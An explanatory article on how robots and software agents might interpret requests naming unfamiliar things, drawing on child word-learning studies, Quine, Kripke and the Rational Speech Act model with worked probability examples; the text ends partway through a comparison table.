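# How AI agents should interpret instructions that refer to things they have never encountered

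## What counts as an unfamiliar reference

People often ask for things, such as a kitchen gadget, a spare part or a computer program, by names the listener does not know. The referent of a word or phrase is the particular thing it refers to on a given occasion. A reference is unfamiliar when the listener does not know the word, has never encountered the thing, or both. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how children handle such requests. Robots and software agents that take instructions in ordinary language now face them too.

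A household robot might see a cup, a spoon and a utensil it cannot name on a kitchen counter. If a person tells it, "Bring me the dax," then "dax" is a novel word, one that has no meaning for the listener. Experimenters use invented words like "dax" so that no child can have heard them before. The unnamed utensil is a novel object, one of a kind that the listener has not met or cannot name. The three objects make up the candidate set, the things the listener considers as possible referents.

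The obvious move is for the robot to hand over the unfamiliar utensil, inferring by exclusion that it is the "dax" because the cup and the spoon already have names. This is often a good guess, but it assumes that the dax is among the objects the robot is considering and that the person would not use a second name for a cup. The robot can't check either assumption by looking at the counter.

### Different situations behind the same command

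| Situation | What the person wants | If the robot brings an unnamed utensil |
|---|---|---|
| Novel word, one novel object in view | The unnamed utensil | Right |
| Novel word for a familiar object | The cup, which the family calls by its brand name | Wrong |
| Novel word, several novel objects in view | One of three unnamed gadgets on the counter | Right one time in three, by luck |
| Thing out of view | A peeler in a closed drawer | Wrong |
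| Thing that does not exist | A gadget that the person gave away last year and forgot about | Wrong |
| Thing that the speaker has misnamed | The spoon, because the person mixed up two words | Wrong |

Software agents face the same possibilities. Suppose a user tells an agent to "run the file through dax", and the agent has a web search, a calendar and a third tool with no description. "Dax" could be the third tool, the office nickname for the search tool, a program that isn't installed on the machine, or a typo.

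In homes with two languages, familiar objects routinely have two names, so a spoon is also a "cuchara". *The role of developmental change and linguistic experience in the mutual exclusivity effect* (Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues, 2020) pooled earlier experiments and found that children learning several languages were less inclined than other children to give a new word to the unnamed object. Only twelve measurements came from multilingual children, but the result fits the idea that the inference is less useful to a listener who is used to things having two names.

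When three unnamed gadgets are on the counter, the referent is ambiguous, meaning that several things fit the instruction equally well. The usual examples involve words the robot knows. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) uses "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table" in a scene with several blocks, and *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) has "the cup" in a room with more than one. A robot that knows the word "cup" can at least count the cups, but if the word "dax" is new to it, it cannot tell whether one of the gadgets is a dax, or all three, or none.

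A referent is missing when nothing in the scene matches the instruction. Yeke and colleagues' example is a request for a rubber duck where there is no rubber duck. A single picture cannot show whether the duck is in the next room or nowhere, and what to do next depends on which is true. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, discuss a robot whose user wants a toy car from under a table, where the robot cannot see. They class this as uncertainty, a lack of information, and the remedy is to move to get a better view. They class a request for "the apple" where there are several apples as ambiguity, and a better view would not show which apple the user means.

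Misnaming is the hardest of these cases for a robot to detect, because the word refers to something other than what the person wants. The philosopher Saul Kripke separated the semantic referent, which is what the expression itself picks out, from the speaker's referent. He defined the latter, in a passage that *Kripke on Donnellan* reproduces, as the object the speaker wishes to talk about and believes to be the semantic referent. If someone points at the spoon and asks for "the ladle", the speaker's referent is the spoon, even though "ladle" doesn't mean spoon. Smit, in *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference and Public Reference*, adds a third notion, public reference, which is the object that the cues available to everyone at the time indicate the speaker means. In this example, the pointing indicates the spoon. A robot has no access to the speaker's thoughts, so it can at most work from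 public reference, and "dax" without a gesture gives it very few cues.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) measured in a simulator how alike these situations can look to a machine. A robot arm failed to find the object it was supposed to fetch for one of four reasons: something hid most of the object, the object was absent, the instruction used a name missing from the robot's list of labels, or the light was poor. Pathak and Krishna gave frames from the failed attempts to six vision-language models, which are neural networks that take images and text together and answer in text, locations or plans. When the models could reply that the cause was impossible to determine, the best model named the right cause in 19% of episodes. When they had to pick a cause, the best reached 42%, compared with the 31% that always guessing the most common cause would have scored.

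The pictures contained the answer, since a small classifier that Pathak and Krishna trained on images from the same simulator was right 91% of the time. A covering object, an empty table and a dim room all leave visible traces, so an unknown name is the likely cause when the picture looks normal. The models could also reason about the causes well enough to choose correctly in at least 90% of cases when a sentence of text gave them the relevant fact about the scene. Their difficulty was in getting that fact from the images. These were fairly small open models and the test had about 35 episodes for this kind of failure, so larger systems may well do better.

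Nobody seems to have counted how often people use names that a robot has not encountered. The nearest figure comes from *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which showed indoor videos to 50 non-experts and collected questions they would ask a robot there. Of the 500 questions reviewed, about 32% could not be answered from what the robot could perceive. That figure covers every kind of missing evidence, so the share due to unfamiliar names is unknown. The study also collected questions rather than commands.

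### Why the word and the scene are not enough

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the best-known argument that even a clever listener could not work out the meaning of a word like "dax" from the word and the scene alone, in *Word and Object* (1960).

Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, she says "Gavagai?" the next time a rabbit appears, and the speaker agrees. She asks again in front of an owl, and the speaker disagrees. After enough of these tests, she knows what Quine called the stimulus meaning of the sentence, the sensory stimulations that prompt a speaker to agree or disagree with it.

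A rival linguist might still translate the word as "undetached rabbit part", or as "rabbit time-slice", a brief stretch of a rabbit's existence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that wherever there is a rabbit there is also a rabbit part. Every yes or no that supports the first translation therefore supports the others equally. Pointing does not help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but she would need the local words for "same" and "one", and her rival can translate those differently too, so that the odd translation still fits the answers.

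Quine held that there is no fact of the matter about which translation is correct, a stronger claim than that meanings are hard to discover. The robot doesn't need to settle whether he was right. Most of Quine's rival meanings lead to the same action in a kitchen, because a robot that fetches all the undetached parts of a dax also fetches the dax. The robot also shares the rest of English with the person, while Quine's linguist did not share the local language. But the robot still faces a weaker version of the problem, because a single word in a single scene is compatible with many meanings, and some of them call for different actions.

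The rest of the sentence helps narrow down what an unfamiliar word means. *Beyond Fast Mapping* (Carey, 2011) describes a 1957 experiment in which the psychologist Roger Brown introduced the invented word "seb" while an actor used a strange tool on a strange substance. Children who heard "a seb" took it to mean the tool, those who heard "some seb" took it to mean the substance, and those who heard "sebbing" took it to mean the action. Later researchers found that when the object was a doll, children treated "a dax" as the name of a kind of thing and "Dax" as the name of one individual, but they did not accept a proper name for a box.

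The robot learns less from "Bring me the dax" than from any of these. The dax is presumably something it can carry, but "the" doesn't show whether it is a substance like milk or an object like a spoon. A new word can also name a property instead of a whole object. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a child who hears "turquoise" said about a turquoise ball. If she already knows "ball", she may take the new word for the colour. She would be ruling out what already has a name, as the robot did when it chose the unnamed utensil, but applying the new word to a property of a familiar object.

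### Finding the referent and learning the word

If the robot brings the utensil and the person is satisfied, the robot has found the referent for this command. But it may still be unable to tell whether "dax" covers every utensil of that shape, only the metal ones, or this one alone, and it may have no record of the word tomorrow.

Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Using Speakers' Referential Intentions to Model Early Cross-Situational Word Learning*, call word learning a "chicken and egg" problem. Knowing what speakers mean would make it easy to learn the words, and knowing the words would make it easy to tell what speakers mean, but a beginner knows neither. McMurray, Horst and Samuelson (2012), in *Word learning emerges from the interaction of online referent selection*, criticize earlier theories for assuming that picking out the referent of a new word amounts to learning it. Kucker,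 McMurray and Samuelson (2015), in *Slowing Down Fast Mapping*, say that the two happen on different timescales. Children choose a referent in "situation time", to get through the present exchange, and build up a vocabulary in "developmental time", over many encounters.

Choosing the right object for a new word and remembering the word later can each happen without the other. Young children who choose the right object may fail to remember its name minutes later. And when experiments present several new words and several new objects at once, with no clue to how they match, people still learn the pairs over many trials by noticing which words and objects appear together. Remembering later which object a word went with is called retention. A fair test of retention offers other objects that are equally unfamiliar, since a child choosing between the new object and a spoon can exclude the spoon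 again.

The phrase "fast mapping" has blurred this distinction for decades. It comes from studies that Carey ran with Elsa Bartlett in the 1970s, in which a preschool teacher asked for "the chromium tray, not the red one", using "chromium" for olive green. All fourteen children in the pilot brought the right tray, but they hardly needed the word because the teacher had ruled out the only other tray. The researchers were interested in what the children retained. Weeks later, more than half of the children across the pilot and a second study showed some trace of the word in their vocabulary, but only 2 of 34 had matched it fully to olive green by the end of testing. Some thought it meant green, and others grouped it with brown and grey.

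Swingley points out that Carey and Bartlett found it notable that children made a new entry for the word so quickly and kept it for days. Other researchers then applied the term "fast mapping" to merely choosing the unnamed object. Lewis and colleagues find the label confusing because it conflates a choice in the moment with a lasting link between a sound and a meaning. They add that the evidence for a lasting link came from children who had extra help, either an explicit contrast like the teacher's or an earlier look at the object.

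### An effect, an inference and a theory

"Mutual exclusivity", the other common name in this field, has a similar problem. Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel coined it in 1988 for the theory that children at first assume each object has only one label. Other researchers later used the name for the experiment and its result as well. Lewis and colleagues observe that researchers who rejected the theory then had to use its name for their own experiments.

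They address this by distinguishing four things. The paradigm is the experimental set-up, in which a researcher shows a child a ball and a whisk, says "Show me the dax", and sees which one the child chooses. The mutual exclusivity effect is the observed tendency to choose the novel object on hearing a novel word, whatever explains it. The inference is whatever goes on in the child's mind to produce that choice, and a theory explains where the inference comes from.

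The separation matters because different processes can produce the same choice. A child might have an inborn bias towards one name per thing, or might have learned from experience that languages mostly work that way. She might also be making a pragmatic inference, which means working out what a speaker means from the situation and from the words the speaker did and didn't choose. In that case, she reasons that a person who wanted the ball would have said "ball". This inference depends on common ground, the knowledge that speaker and listener both have and know they share, because the speaker has to know that the child knows the word "ball".

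The child may also be doing something simpler. Kucker and colleagues cite an experiment in which two-year-olds picked a word's referent based only on which object was newest to them, and argue that competition between simple associations could produce the whole effect without any rule about names. A robot that always grabbed the least familiar object on the counter would also pass the dax test. It would fail when asked for the spoon, which is one reason Lewis and colleagues included requests for familiar objects in their experiments. But a robot that grabbed the least familiar object only when it heard an unfamiliar word would pass both tests, and its choices on those trials would not show whether it was using a rule about names.

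### Four possible responses

The robot at the counter can respond in four ways. It can infer the most likely referent, by exclusion or by reasoning about the person, and bring the utensil. It can look by opening the drawer, checking the next room or searching a database for the word. It can ask the person which thing is the dax, or whether the utensil is the one they want. Or it can decline, leaving everything where it is and explaining that it can't find anything by that name.

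Robotics researchers often group the last two as abstention, which means withholding an action and either explaining why or asking a question, instead of acting on a guess. Yeke and colleagues use the term this way, so a robot that asks "Which one is the dax?" counts as abstaining even if it fetches the utensil a moment later.

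## Choosing the unfamiliar object by exclusion

The exclusion inference, by which the robot settles on the unnamed utensil, needs four premises:

1. The dax is one of the things in view.
2. The robot knows the names of the familiar things.
3. The person would have used those names to ask for those things.
4. Only one other thing is in view.

If all four are true, the dax has to be the utensil. But any one of them can be false. The dax might be in a closed drawer, the family might call the cup by its brand name, or there might be several gadgets on the counter that the robot has no name for. The robot might also have stored "spoon" as the name of the object people call a dax, and so rule out the right object.

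Psychologists often reduce the inference to the rule that each object has only one name. *A Continuity in Logical Development*, a study of how toddlers reason, explains why the rule is not enough. Under that rule, "dax" can't refer to a ball, which already has a name, but it might not refer to the strange object beside the ball either. The listener also has to assume that the word refers to one of the objects in view.

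The inference also assumes that "dax" names a kind of thing, but not every word does. *Children's understanding of demonstratives* tested German-speaking children aged five to seven on words that work like "this" and "that", which can refer to a different ball when the speaker moves. Most of the children tended to treat two such words as fixed names for two different balls, a mistake that exclusion led them to make.

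### The odds for the unnamed utensil

Suppose the robot puts the chance that the dax is out of view at 10%, and the chance that "dax" is another word for the cup or the spoon at 5%. These figures are invented, but they show how the premises combine. The dax cannot be both out of view and on the counter, so the two chances add up, and the unnamed utensil gets what is left:

1 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.85

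An 85% chance may be good enough for fetching a utensil. But if there are two nameless gadgets on the counter and the robot has no reason to prefer either, each has only a 42.5% chance of being the right one. With three gadgets, each has about a 28% chance. In general, the chance for each nameless object is (1 − *h* − *s*) / *n*, where *h* is the chance that the intended object is out of view, *s* is the chance that the word is a second name for something familiar, and *n* is the number of nameless objects in view.

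This assumes that *h* and *s* stay the same however many gadgets there are. Arguably, another plausible candidate on the counter makes it less likely that the dax is elsewhere. If the second gadget counts for as much as the first, the weights are 85, 85, 10 and 5, and each gadget has a 46% chance of being the dax, so the robot is still more likely to be wrong than right whichever one it picks.

Clearing up the other doubts would hardly help. With two gadgets, a robot that knew for certain that the dax was on the counter, and that it was neither the cup nor the spoon, would still have only a 50% chance of choosing correctly. With one gadget, *h* and *s* would have to add up to 57.5% before that chance fell to 42.5%. So a robot should first count the objects it has no name for.

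### What children do with a new word

Markman and Wachtel published the best-known experiments in 1988. As *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity* recounts, three-year-olds choosing between a familiar object and a novel one readily applied a new word to the novel one. When only a familiar object was present, they tended to resist giving it a second name and took the word to mean one of the object's parts or attributes. If a robot reasoned the same way and saw only a cup, it might take an unfamiliar word such as "dax" to mean the handle.

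Halberda (2003), in *The development of a word-learning strategy*, looked for the age at which the inference begins. Infants sat on a parent's lap in front of two screens, one showing a car and the other a phototube, an electronic part that served as the novel object. After three seconds of silence, a recorded voice said something like "Look at that dax. Dax!" Because an infant might just like looking at phototubes, Halberda compared where the infants looked over the next four seconds with where they had looked during the silence.

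The 17-month-olds looked more at the phototube after hearing "dax". The 16-month-olds showed no clear change. The 14-month-olds looked more at the car, and by the end of the four seconds they were looking at the phototube on only 20% of the trials. All three groups looked at the right object when the voice named a cup, a ball or a car, so the youngest infants understood the task. When Halberda repeated the experiment with eleven more infants of about 14 months and left out the names, they did not turn to the car, so the new word had caused the shift.

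The groups were small, with 10 to 16 infants each, and the exact age is in dispute. *Semantic priming supports infants' ability to learn names of unseen objects* describes the evidence for exclusion before 18 months as mixed. Children do not learn their first words this way, because a listener who knows no names has nothing to exclude. A robot with a short list of labels is in a similar position, because it has no names for most of the objects in the kitchen and *n* is large.

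The meta-analysis by Lewis and colleagues gives the best estimate of how strong the tendency is. It combines 146 effect sizes from 48 papers, and the public dataset, *Mutual exclusivity*, lists 2,505 participants. Overall, children chose or looked at the novel object more often than chance by 1.27 standard deviations (Cohen's *d* = 1.27, 95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.55), which is a very large effect for experimental psychology. The effect grew with age. It also appeared in studies of children with autism, Down syndrome, language delays or hearing loss, although it was smaller than in typically developing children of the same age.

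These figures measure how strongly children make the inference, not how often it would be right in an ordinary kitchen. In the standard task, the experimenter makes sure that the right object is on the table and that only one object lacks a name. Lewis and colleagues also left out experiments with conflicting cues, such as a speaker who looks at the familiar object while saying the new word. The first and last premises were therefore true by design in the scenes the children saw.

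Lewis and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 154 two- and three-year-olds at a museum. A cartoon fox on a tablet asked for things like a funnel or a kumquat, which few children that age can name. On half of these trials, the other picture showed something familiar, such as a ball, and the children chose the novel object 84% of the time. On the other half, both pictures showed unfamiliar things, but the tablet had just named one of them, and the children chose the one it hadn't named 77% of the time.

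Children who did better on a 20-word vocabulary test made the inference more reliably, and age did not help predict their performance once the researchers accounted for vocabulary. Vocabulary also mattered on the trials with two unfamiliar objects, where no word the children already knew could help. This suggests that children with large vocabularies aren't just surer that a ball is called a "ball". Perhaps knowing more words gives a child more evidence that things usually have one name each. Some children may also just be quicker at handling words, which would improve both scores.

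### How well the listener knows the other names

The second premise is that the listener knows the names of the familiar things. Grassmann, Schulze and Tomasello (2015), in *Children's level of word knowledge predicts their exclusion of familiar objects*, showed that this knowledge comes in degrees. They tested 66 German-speaking children aged two to four in two sessions. In one session, each novel object lay beside something every child could name, such as a shoe or a banana. In the other, it lay beside something whose name the child probably understood but did not use, such as a corkscrew or a strainer for four-year-olds.

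Afterwards, the experimenter went through a picture book with each child to find out how well they knew each name. Some children said the name unprompted, some said it when the experimenter pointed and asked, and others could only point to the right picture when they heard the name. The table gives the share of trials on which the children chose the novel object.

| What the child could do with the familiar object's name | Age 2 | Age 3 | Age 4 |
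|---|---|---|---|
| Understand it only | 51% | 50% | 41% |
| Say it when asked | 70% | 59% | 89% |
| Say it unprompted | 80% | 79% | 94% |

Children who understood the name but couldn't produce it were guessing, even at four. How well children knew the name accounted for about 16% of the variation in their choices, and age for about 2%. Part of the reason may be that a child fetching a strainer hears the word and has to find the object, while a child excluding a strainer sees the object and has to come up with the word.

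The children may also have found it harder to tell which object was new, because corkscrews are probably stranger to look at than bananas. The second experiment by Lewis and colleagues makes this explanation less likely. They showed 110 children aged two to four a pair of odd household items, such as a drain catcher. The experimenter named one item once, twice or three times ("Look at the dax") and drew attention to the other without naming it ("And this one is cool too"). Then she asked for "the zot". Although the children had seen both items, they were more likely to pick the unnamed one when they had heard the other's name more often. Each extra naming raised the odds by about 60%. Because the researchers varied the naming themselves, this is causal evidence, which the vocabulary scores could not provide.

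A robot can also take this into account, because image-recognition systems usually attach a confidence score to each label. Suppose it is only 60% sure that the spoon is a spoon. Then there is a 40% chance that both objects are nameless, and the chance that the utensil is the right object is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%, ignoring other doubts. A system that keeps only the top label for each object would treat the utensil as certain.

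### Listeners who are used to two names

The third premise, that the person would have used the familiar name, looks weakest in a home with two languages. In the meta-analysis, the effect was weaker among multilingual children, at 0.57 with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 1.28, so those studies alone could not rule out zero effect.

*When Language Background Does Not Matter* (Bleijlevens, Ciesla and Behne, 2025) reports a larger and more careful comparison. The researchers registered their plan in advance and tested 37 monolingual and 37 bilingual three-year-olds, all of whom had German as a first language. The bilingual children heard another language 43% of the time on average. In an online video, a cartoon bear stood behind a car and an unfamiliar object and asked in German for "the ergi". Both groups chose the unfamiliar object well above chance, which shows that bilingual children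 make the inference. The researchers found no difference between the groups, but each child had only one trial of this kind, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

Bleijlevens and colleagues suggest several reasons why some earlier studies found a gap. Bilingual children often know fewer words in each language, as they did in this study, and exclusion is weaker when children don't know the familiar object's name well, as Grassmann and colleagues found. This wasn't a problem with the bear's car, because nearly all German-speaking children can say the word for it by two and a half. Some bilingual children in earlier studies may also have been uncomfortable in the language of the test, and many of the samples were small or unbalanced. Several studies published too late for the meta-analysis found no gap either.

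So experience with two names per object does not seem to stop children from choosing by exclusion. A 1990 experiment cited by Bleijlevens and colleagues suggests that they may apply the one-name rule separately within each language. A child who knows "spoon" can then accept "cuchara" for the same object from a Spanish speaker, and still reason that an English speaker asking for "the dax" doesn't mean the spoon. To do this, the child has to keep track of who is talking. Kalashnikova, Mattock and Monaghan (2016) found that children failed to accept two names for one object when they heard the speakers only in audio recordings, and concluded that setting the rule aside depends on a developing ability to use information from the conversation.

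The robot's estimate therefore depends more on how this person talks than on how many languages are spoken in the house. If the person mixes languages freely and the robot knows only one of them, *s* might be 25% instead of 5%, and the chance that the person means the utensil drops from 85% to 65%. If the robot knows both sets of names, or can tell which language the person is speaking, most of that doubt disappears.

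### What the listener might be doing

Apart from the pragmatic explanation, the main proposals for what produces the effect need no reasoning about the speaker at all.

Markman's own explanation is a constraint on word learning. Grassmann (2009) describes it as an assumption that children bring to the task from the start, rooted in how they sort things into categories. It is a bias rather than a strict law, since children do learn that a dog is also an animal. But a constraint present from the start does not explain why the effect keeps growing with age and vocabulary. It is also unclear why it should matter how well a child knows the word "corkscrew", because the corkscrew has a name either way. Defenders can reply that the constraint stays constant while children get better at retrieving the names it works on. Lewis and colleagues prefer computer models of word learning, in which growth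 with experience needs no extra assumption. In the model by Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum, for instance, exclusion gets stronger each time the learner hears the familiar word used for the familiar object.

Mervis, Golinkoff and Bertrand instead proposed the novel-name–nameless-category principle, by which children look for something nameless to go with the new name and never need to reject the ball. On their account, children acquire the principle after the vocabulary spurt, a period of rapid word learning in the second year, but the meta-analysis shows a more gradual rise that continues for years. Halberda also argued that the principle does not fit his results with 14-month-olds. If the infants had been undecided about whether the word meant the car or the phototube, they should have kept looking back and forth, but they settled on the car.

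Halberda proposed instead that children work by elimination, using the argument "A or B; not A; therefore B" (a disjunctive syllogism). On this account, the 14-month-olds checked the car first and then got stuck there or ran out of time. He acknowledged that any name might simply draw a young infant's attention to an object with a known name, and suggested testing this by asking for a ball when only the car and the phototube were on the screens.

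A 2006 study by Halberda of three- and four-year-olds and adults gave better evidence for elimination. Participants who were already looking at the novel object when they heard the new word tended to look at the familiar object and then back, as if to rule out the familiar one first. They would not have needed to look away if they were simply matching a new name to a nameless object.

Bleijlevens and Behne (2024), in *Young Children and Adults Use Reasoning by Exclusion*, found the same double check in younger children, filmed through webcams at home. From about 2.4 years of age, children double-checked more often for a new word than for a familiar one. The age is approximate because it rests on about 50 usable trials of each kind. Children under 2.4 picked the right object without double-checking, so they may have been avoiding the object they could name. Bleijlevens and Behne also point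 out that a double check does not prove that a child is using strict logic. The child may be thinking "not the car, so probably the other one" rather than "so it must be the other one". A robot needs the weaker inference, since 85% means "probably" and not "must".

The simplest proposal is that children are drawn to whatever is new. Mather (2013) argues in *Bootstrapping the early lexicon* that this idea deserves serious consideration. The standard experiment cannot rule it out, because the nameless object is nearly always the newest one too. Noticing that something is new may also be easier than recalling a name for everything in the room, and even very young infants prefer to look at new things. Mather cites experiments in which two-year-olds gave a new word to the most novel object even when it was an unusual example of a kind they could name. Similarly, a robot built on this principle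 and asked for a "dax" would bring an oddly shaped cup if that were the most novel object, even if it already had the word "cup" in its vocabulary.

Bleijlevens and Behne separated an object's newness from its lack of a known name. They tested 75 two- and three-year-olds and 112 adults. Some had the usual choice between a familiar object and an unfamiliar one, and both age groups picked the unfamiliar object well above chance. The others saw two nameless objects. One had already drifted across the screen for a total of 32 seconds, with music but no speaker, and the other was completely new. When a bear character asked for "the modi", both children and adults chose between them at random, and the children didn't look longer at the newer one either.

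This conflicts with some earlier studies, and Bleijlevens and Behne offer two reasons. Several of those studies did not check whether children would have reached for the newest toy without hearing a new word. In others, the same speaker had presented the first object without naming it, so children could have reasoned that she would have named it earlier if she meant it. Novelty may still matter for infants, who were too young for this experiment. Mather notes that infants in one study matched a new word to a new object faster when something they could name was also in view, which suggests that both novelty and names may matter.

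The evidence suggests that children over two choose the new object by exclusion rather than because new things attract them, but it doesn't show why they excluded the car. They may have ruled it out because it already had a name, or because they expected the bear to say "car" if it wanted the car. Either reason would lead to the same glance and choice.

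## Reasoning from the speaker's choice of words

A child makes a pragmatic inference when she rules out the car because she expects the bear to ask for it by saying "car". If the counter held only the cup and the unnamed utensil, the robot would likewise reason that a person who wanted the cup would have said "cup", so the speaker probably wants the utensil.

The robot would make the same choice if it assumed that each object has only one name. The pragmatic argument allows the cup to have any number of names and depends on which one this person would use, so its strength varies with what the robot knows about her.

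The idea goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who in 1975 described conversation as a form of rational, cooperative action. Under his cooperative principle, people expect each other to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear, so a listener can often work out more than the words literally mean. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, give the example "some of the letters had checks inside", which suggests that not all did, because a helpful speaker who knew that all did would have said so.

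The linguist Eve Clark applied this kind of reasoning to word learning with two principles. Her principle of contrast holds that any two words differ in meaning, so a speaker who uses a different word probably has something different in mind. Contrast alone doesn't rule out the cup, because "dax" could mean a chipped cup. Her principle of conventionality holds that certain meanings have a usual word, which speakers of a language expect each other to use. This helps to rule out the cup, because a person who just wanted the cup would be expected to say "cup".

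Diesendruck and Markson (2001), in *Children's Avoidance of Lexical Overlap*, extended the argument from words to any way of referring to something, and added the condition that the listener must believe the speaker knows both expressions. If a speaker has never heard the word "cup", the listener can't infer anything from the speaker's not using it.

### A model of the speaker and the listener

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, expressed Grice's idea in equations. Their approach, now known as the Rational Speech Act model, has three parts. A literal listener takes words at face value, a speaker chooses words by predicting how the literal listener would interpret them, and a pragmatic listener infers the speaker's meaning from that choice.

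The literal listener follows this formula:

L₀(*r* | *u*) ∝ ⟦*u*⟧(*r*) × P(*r*)

Here *r* is a thing the speaker might mean, and *u* is what she says. L₀(*r* | *u*) is the probability the literal listener gives *r* after hearing *u*. P(*r*) is the prior, or how likely *r* seemed before she spoke. ⟦*u*⟧(*r*) equals 1 if *u* is true of *r* and 0 if it is not. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the listener divides each result by the total to make the probabilities add to 1.

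The speaker's formula is:

S(*u* | *r*) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(*r* | *u*) − C(*u*)])

S(*u* | *r*) is the probability that she says *u* when she means *r*. The logarithm measures how well *u* conveys *r*, and C(*u*) is a penalty for saying *u*, which may depend on its length or rarity. The number α measures how consistently she picks the best expression. When α is 1 and all penalties are equal, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so she chooses each expression in proportion to the chance that the literal listener would understand it.

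The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule:

L(*r* | *u*) ∝ S(*u* | *r*) × P(*r*)

He weighs each possible referent by how likely the speaker would have been to say *u* if she meant it.

Goodman and Frank illustrate this with three faces. One has a hat and glasses, one has only glasses, and one has neither. A speaker who can say either "My friend has a hat" or "My friend has glasses" says "My friend has glasses". A literal listener would give each of the two faces with glasses a probability of 1/2, but would be certain after hearing "hat". With α = 1, a speaker who means the face with both therefore says "hat" twice as often as "glasses", which makes the probability of "glasses" 1/3. A speaker who means the face with only glasses always says "glasses". If the faces were equally likely at the start, the pragmatic listener compares these two probabilities of hearing "glasses", 1 and 1/3, and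 gives the face with only glasses a probability of 3/4. A more consistent speaker, with α = 2, would raise that to 5/6.

The result depends on what else the speaker could have said. Suppose α = 1 and she could also say "glasses but no hat" with equal effort. If she meant the face with only glasses, she would use that phrase two times out of three and say just "glasses" the other time. A speaker who meant the other face would also say "glasses" one time in three, so a listener who heard it should consider the two faces equally likely. A listener who overlooks one of the speaker's options can therefore become much too confident.

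Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people online. Each saw three objects that varied in two features, such as colour and shape. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object. A second group bet on which object a speaker meant by a word like "blue". A third did the same for "a word you don't know", and their bets supplied the model's priors. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the average bets of the people given a known word, or 0.87 without the cases in which the model predicted 0 or 100. However, the speakers had only a couple of single words to choose from.

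The people who heard an unknown word were in the same position as the robot. Frank and Goodman's basic model is built for a speaker and listener who share a vocabulary, so an unknown word has no meaning in the model for the listener to reason from. These people's bets therefore measured only which object stood out, and Frank and Goodman could use them as priors.

### When one of the words is new

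To handle "dax", the listener has to infer the word's meaning and the referent together. Goodman and Frank describe an extension that does this:

L(*r*, *m* | *u*) ∝ S(*u* | *r*, *m*) × P(*r*) × P(*m*)

The new symbol *m* stands for a possible meaning of the word, and P(*m*) is how likely that meaning seemed beforehand. The same formula can account for other uncertainty about the speaker, such as what she knows or what she is talking about.

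Suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to want the cup or the utensil, and that "dax" is equally likely to name the utensil or be a second word for the cup. The person only asks for things she has a word for. If "dax" is a second word for the cup, she has no word for the utensil, so she fetches it herself when she wants it. When she asks for the cup, she uses each of her two words half the time.

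| What "dax" means | What she wants | Prior | Chance that she says "dax" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The utensil | The utensil | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| The utensil | The cup | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| The cup | The cup | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| The cup | The utensil | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The robot has heard "dax", so only the rows with a product above zero remain possible. The utensil's product is 1/4 and the products add up to 3/8, so the utensil's probability is 2/3. If the person favours "cup" ten to one, she says "dax" only one time in eleven when she wants the cup. The cup's product then falls to 1/44, and the utensil's probability rises to 11/12, or about 92%.

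With these even priors, the utensil's probability is 1 / (1 + *f*), where *f* is how often a person who knows both words calls the cup a "dax". If she always does, *f* is 1 and the utensil's probability stays at 1/2. A strict rule of one name per object instead sets the prior for "second word for the cup" to zero, which makes the utensil certain whatever *f* is. A milder version of the rule also helps a lot. If the robot thinks that only one new word in ten is a second name, the utensil's probability is 95% even when *f* is 1/2.

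The equations also show where a preference for "cup" could come from. If "cup" and "dax" both pick out only the cup, they are equally informative, and a speaker who cared only about informativeness would use each half the time. With α = 1, a ten-to-one preference for "cup" requires the penalty for using "dax" to be about 2.3 units larger (the natural logarithm of 10). So the thought that "she would have said 'cup'" depends less on how informative the word is than on its being shorter or more common. She may also doubt that the robot knows "dax", but the simple model leaves this out.

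*Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents*, by Smith, Goodman and Frank, presents a fuller model of a learner who considers many possible vocabularies. The learner assumes that there is one correct vocabulary, that everyone else knows it, and that everyone believes the learner knows it too, which the paper compares to "social anxiety". The model needs this assumption because a speaker who knew that the learner was unsure would fit her words to the learner's guesses, and the learner could infer nothing about her vocabulary from what she said. The assumption suits a person who says "Bring me the dax" as if any robot would know what a dax was.

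Even the length of an unknown word can carry some information. "Lee got the car to stop" suggests that Lee did not simply use the brakes, because "Lee stopped the car" would have been shorter. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016), in *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference*, showed that the basic model can't produce this inference, but a model in which the listener is unsure what the words mean can. In one simulation by Smith and colleagues, the learner knew neither of two words, and speakers meant one kind of object 80% of the time. The learner gave that kind a 77% chance after hearing the easier word to say and a 65% chance after the harder one. The effect is weak, but a robot could use it when someone chooses a long, odd name for something on a counter of everyday objects.

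### Tests that separate the two accounts

When researchers change what the speaker knows or replace names with something else, a listener who follows a naming rule chooses differently from one who reasons about the speaker.

| Situation | Prediction from a rule of one name per object | Prediction from reasoning about the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker tells the child a fact about one toy, then asks for a toy by a different fact | The child guesses | The child chooses the other toy |
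| A speaker who doesn't know the first toy's name asks for a toy by a new name | The child chooses the other toy | The child guesses |
| Neither object has a name, but the speaker has already seen one of them and is excited | The child guesses | The child chooses the object that is new to the speaker |
| The speaker has misnamed familiar things | The child chooses the unnamed object as usual | The child is less inclined to choose the unnamed object |

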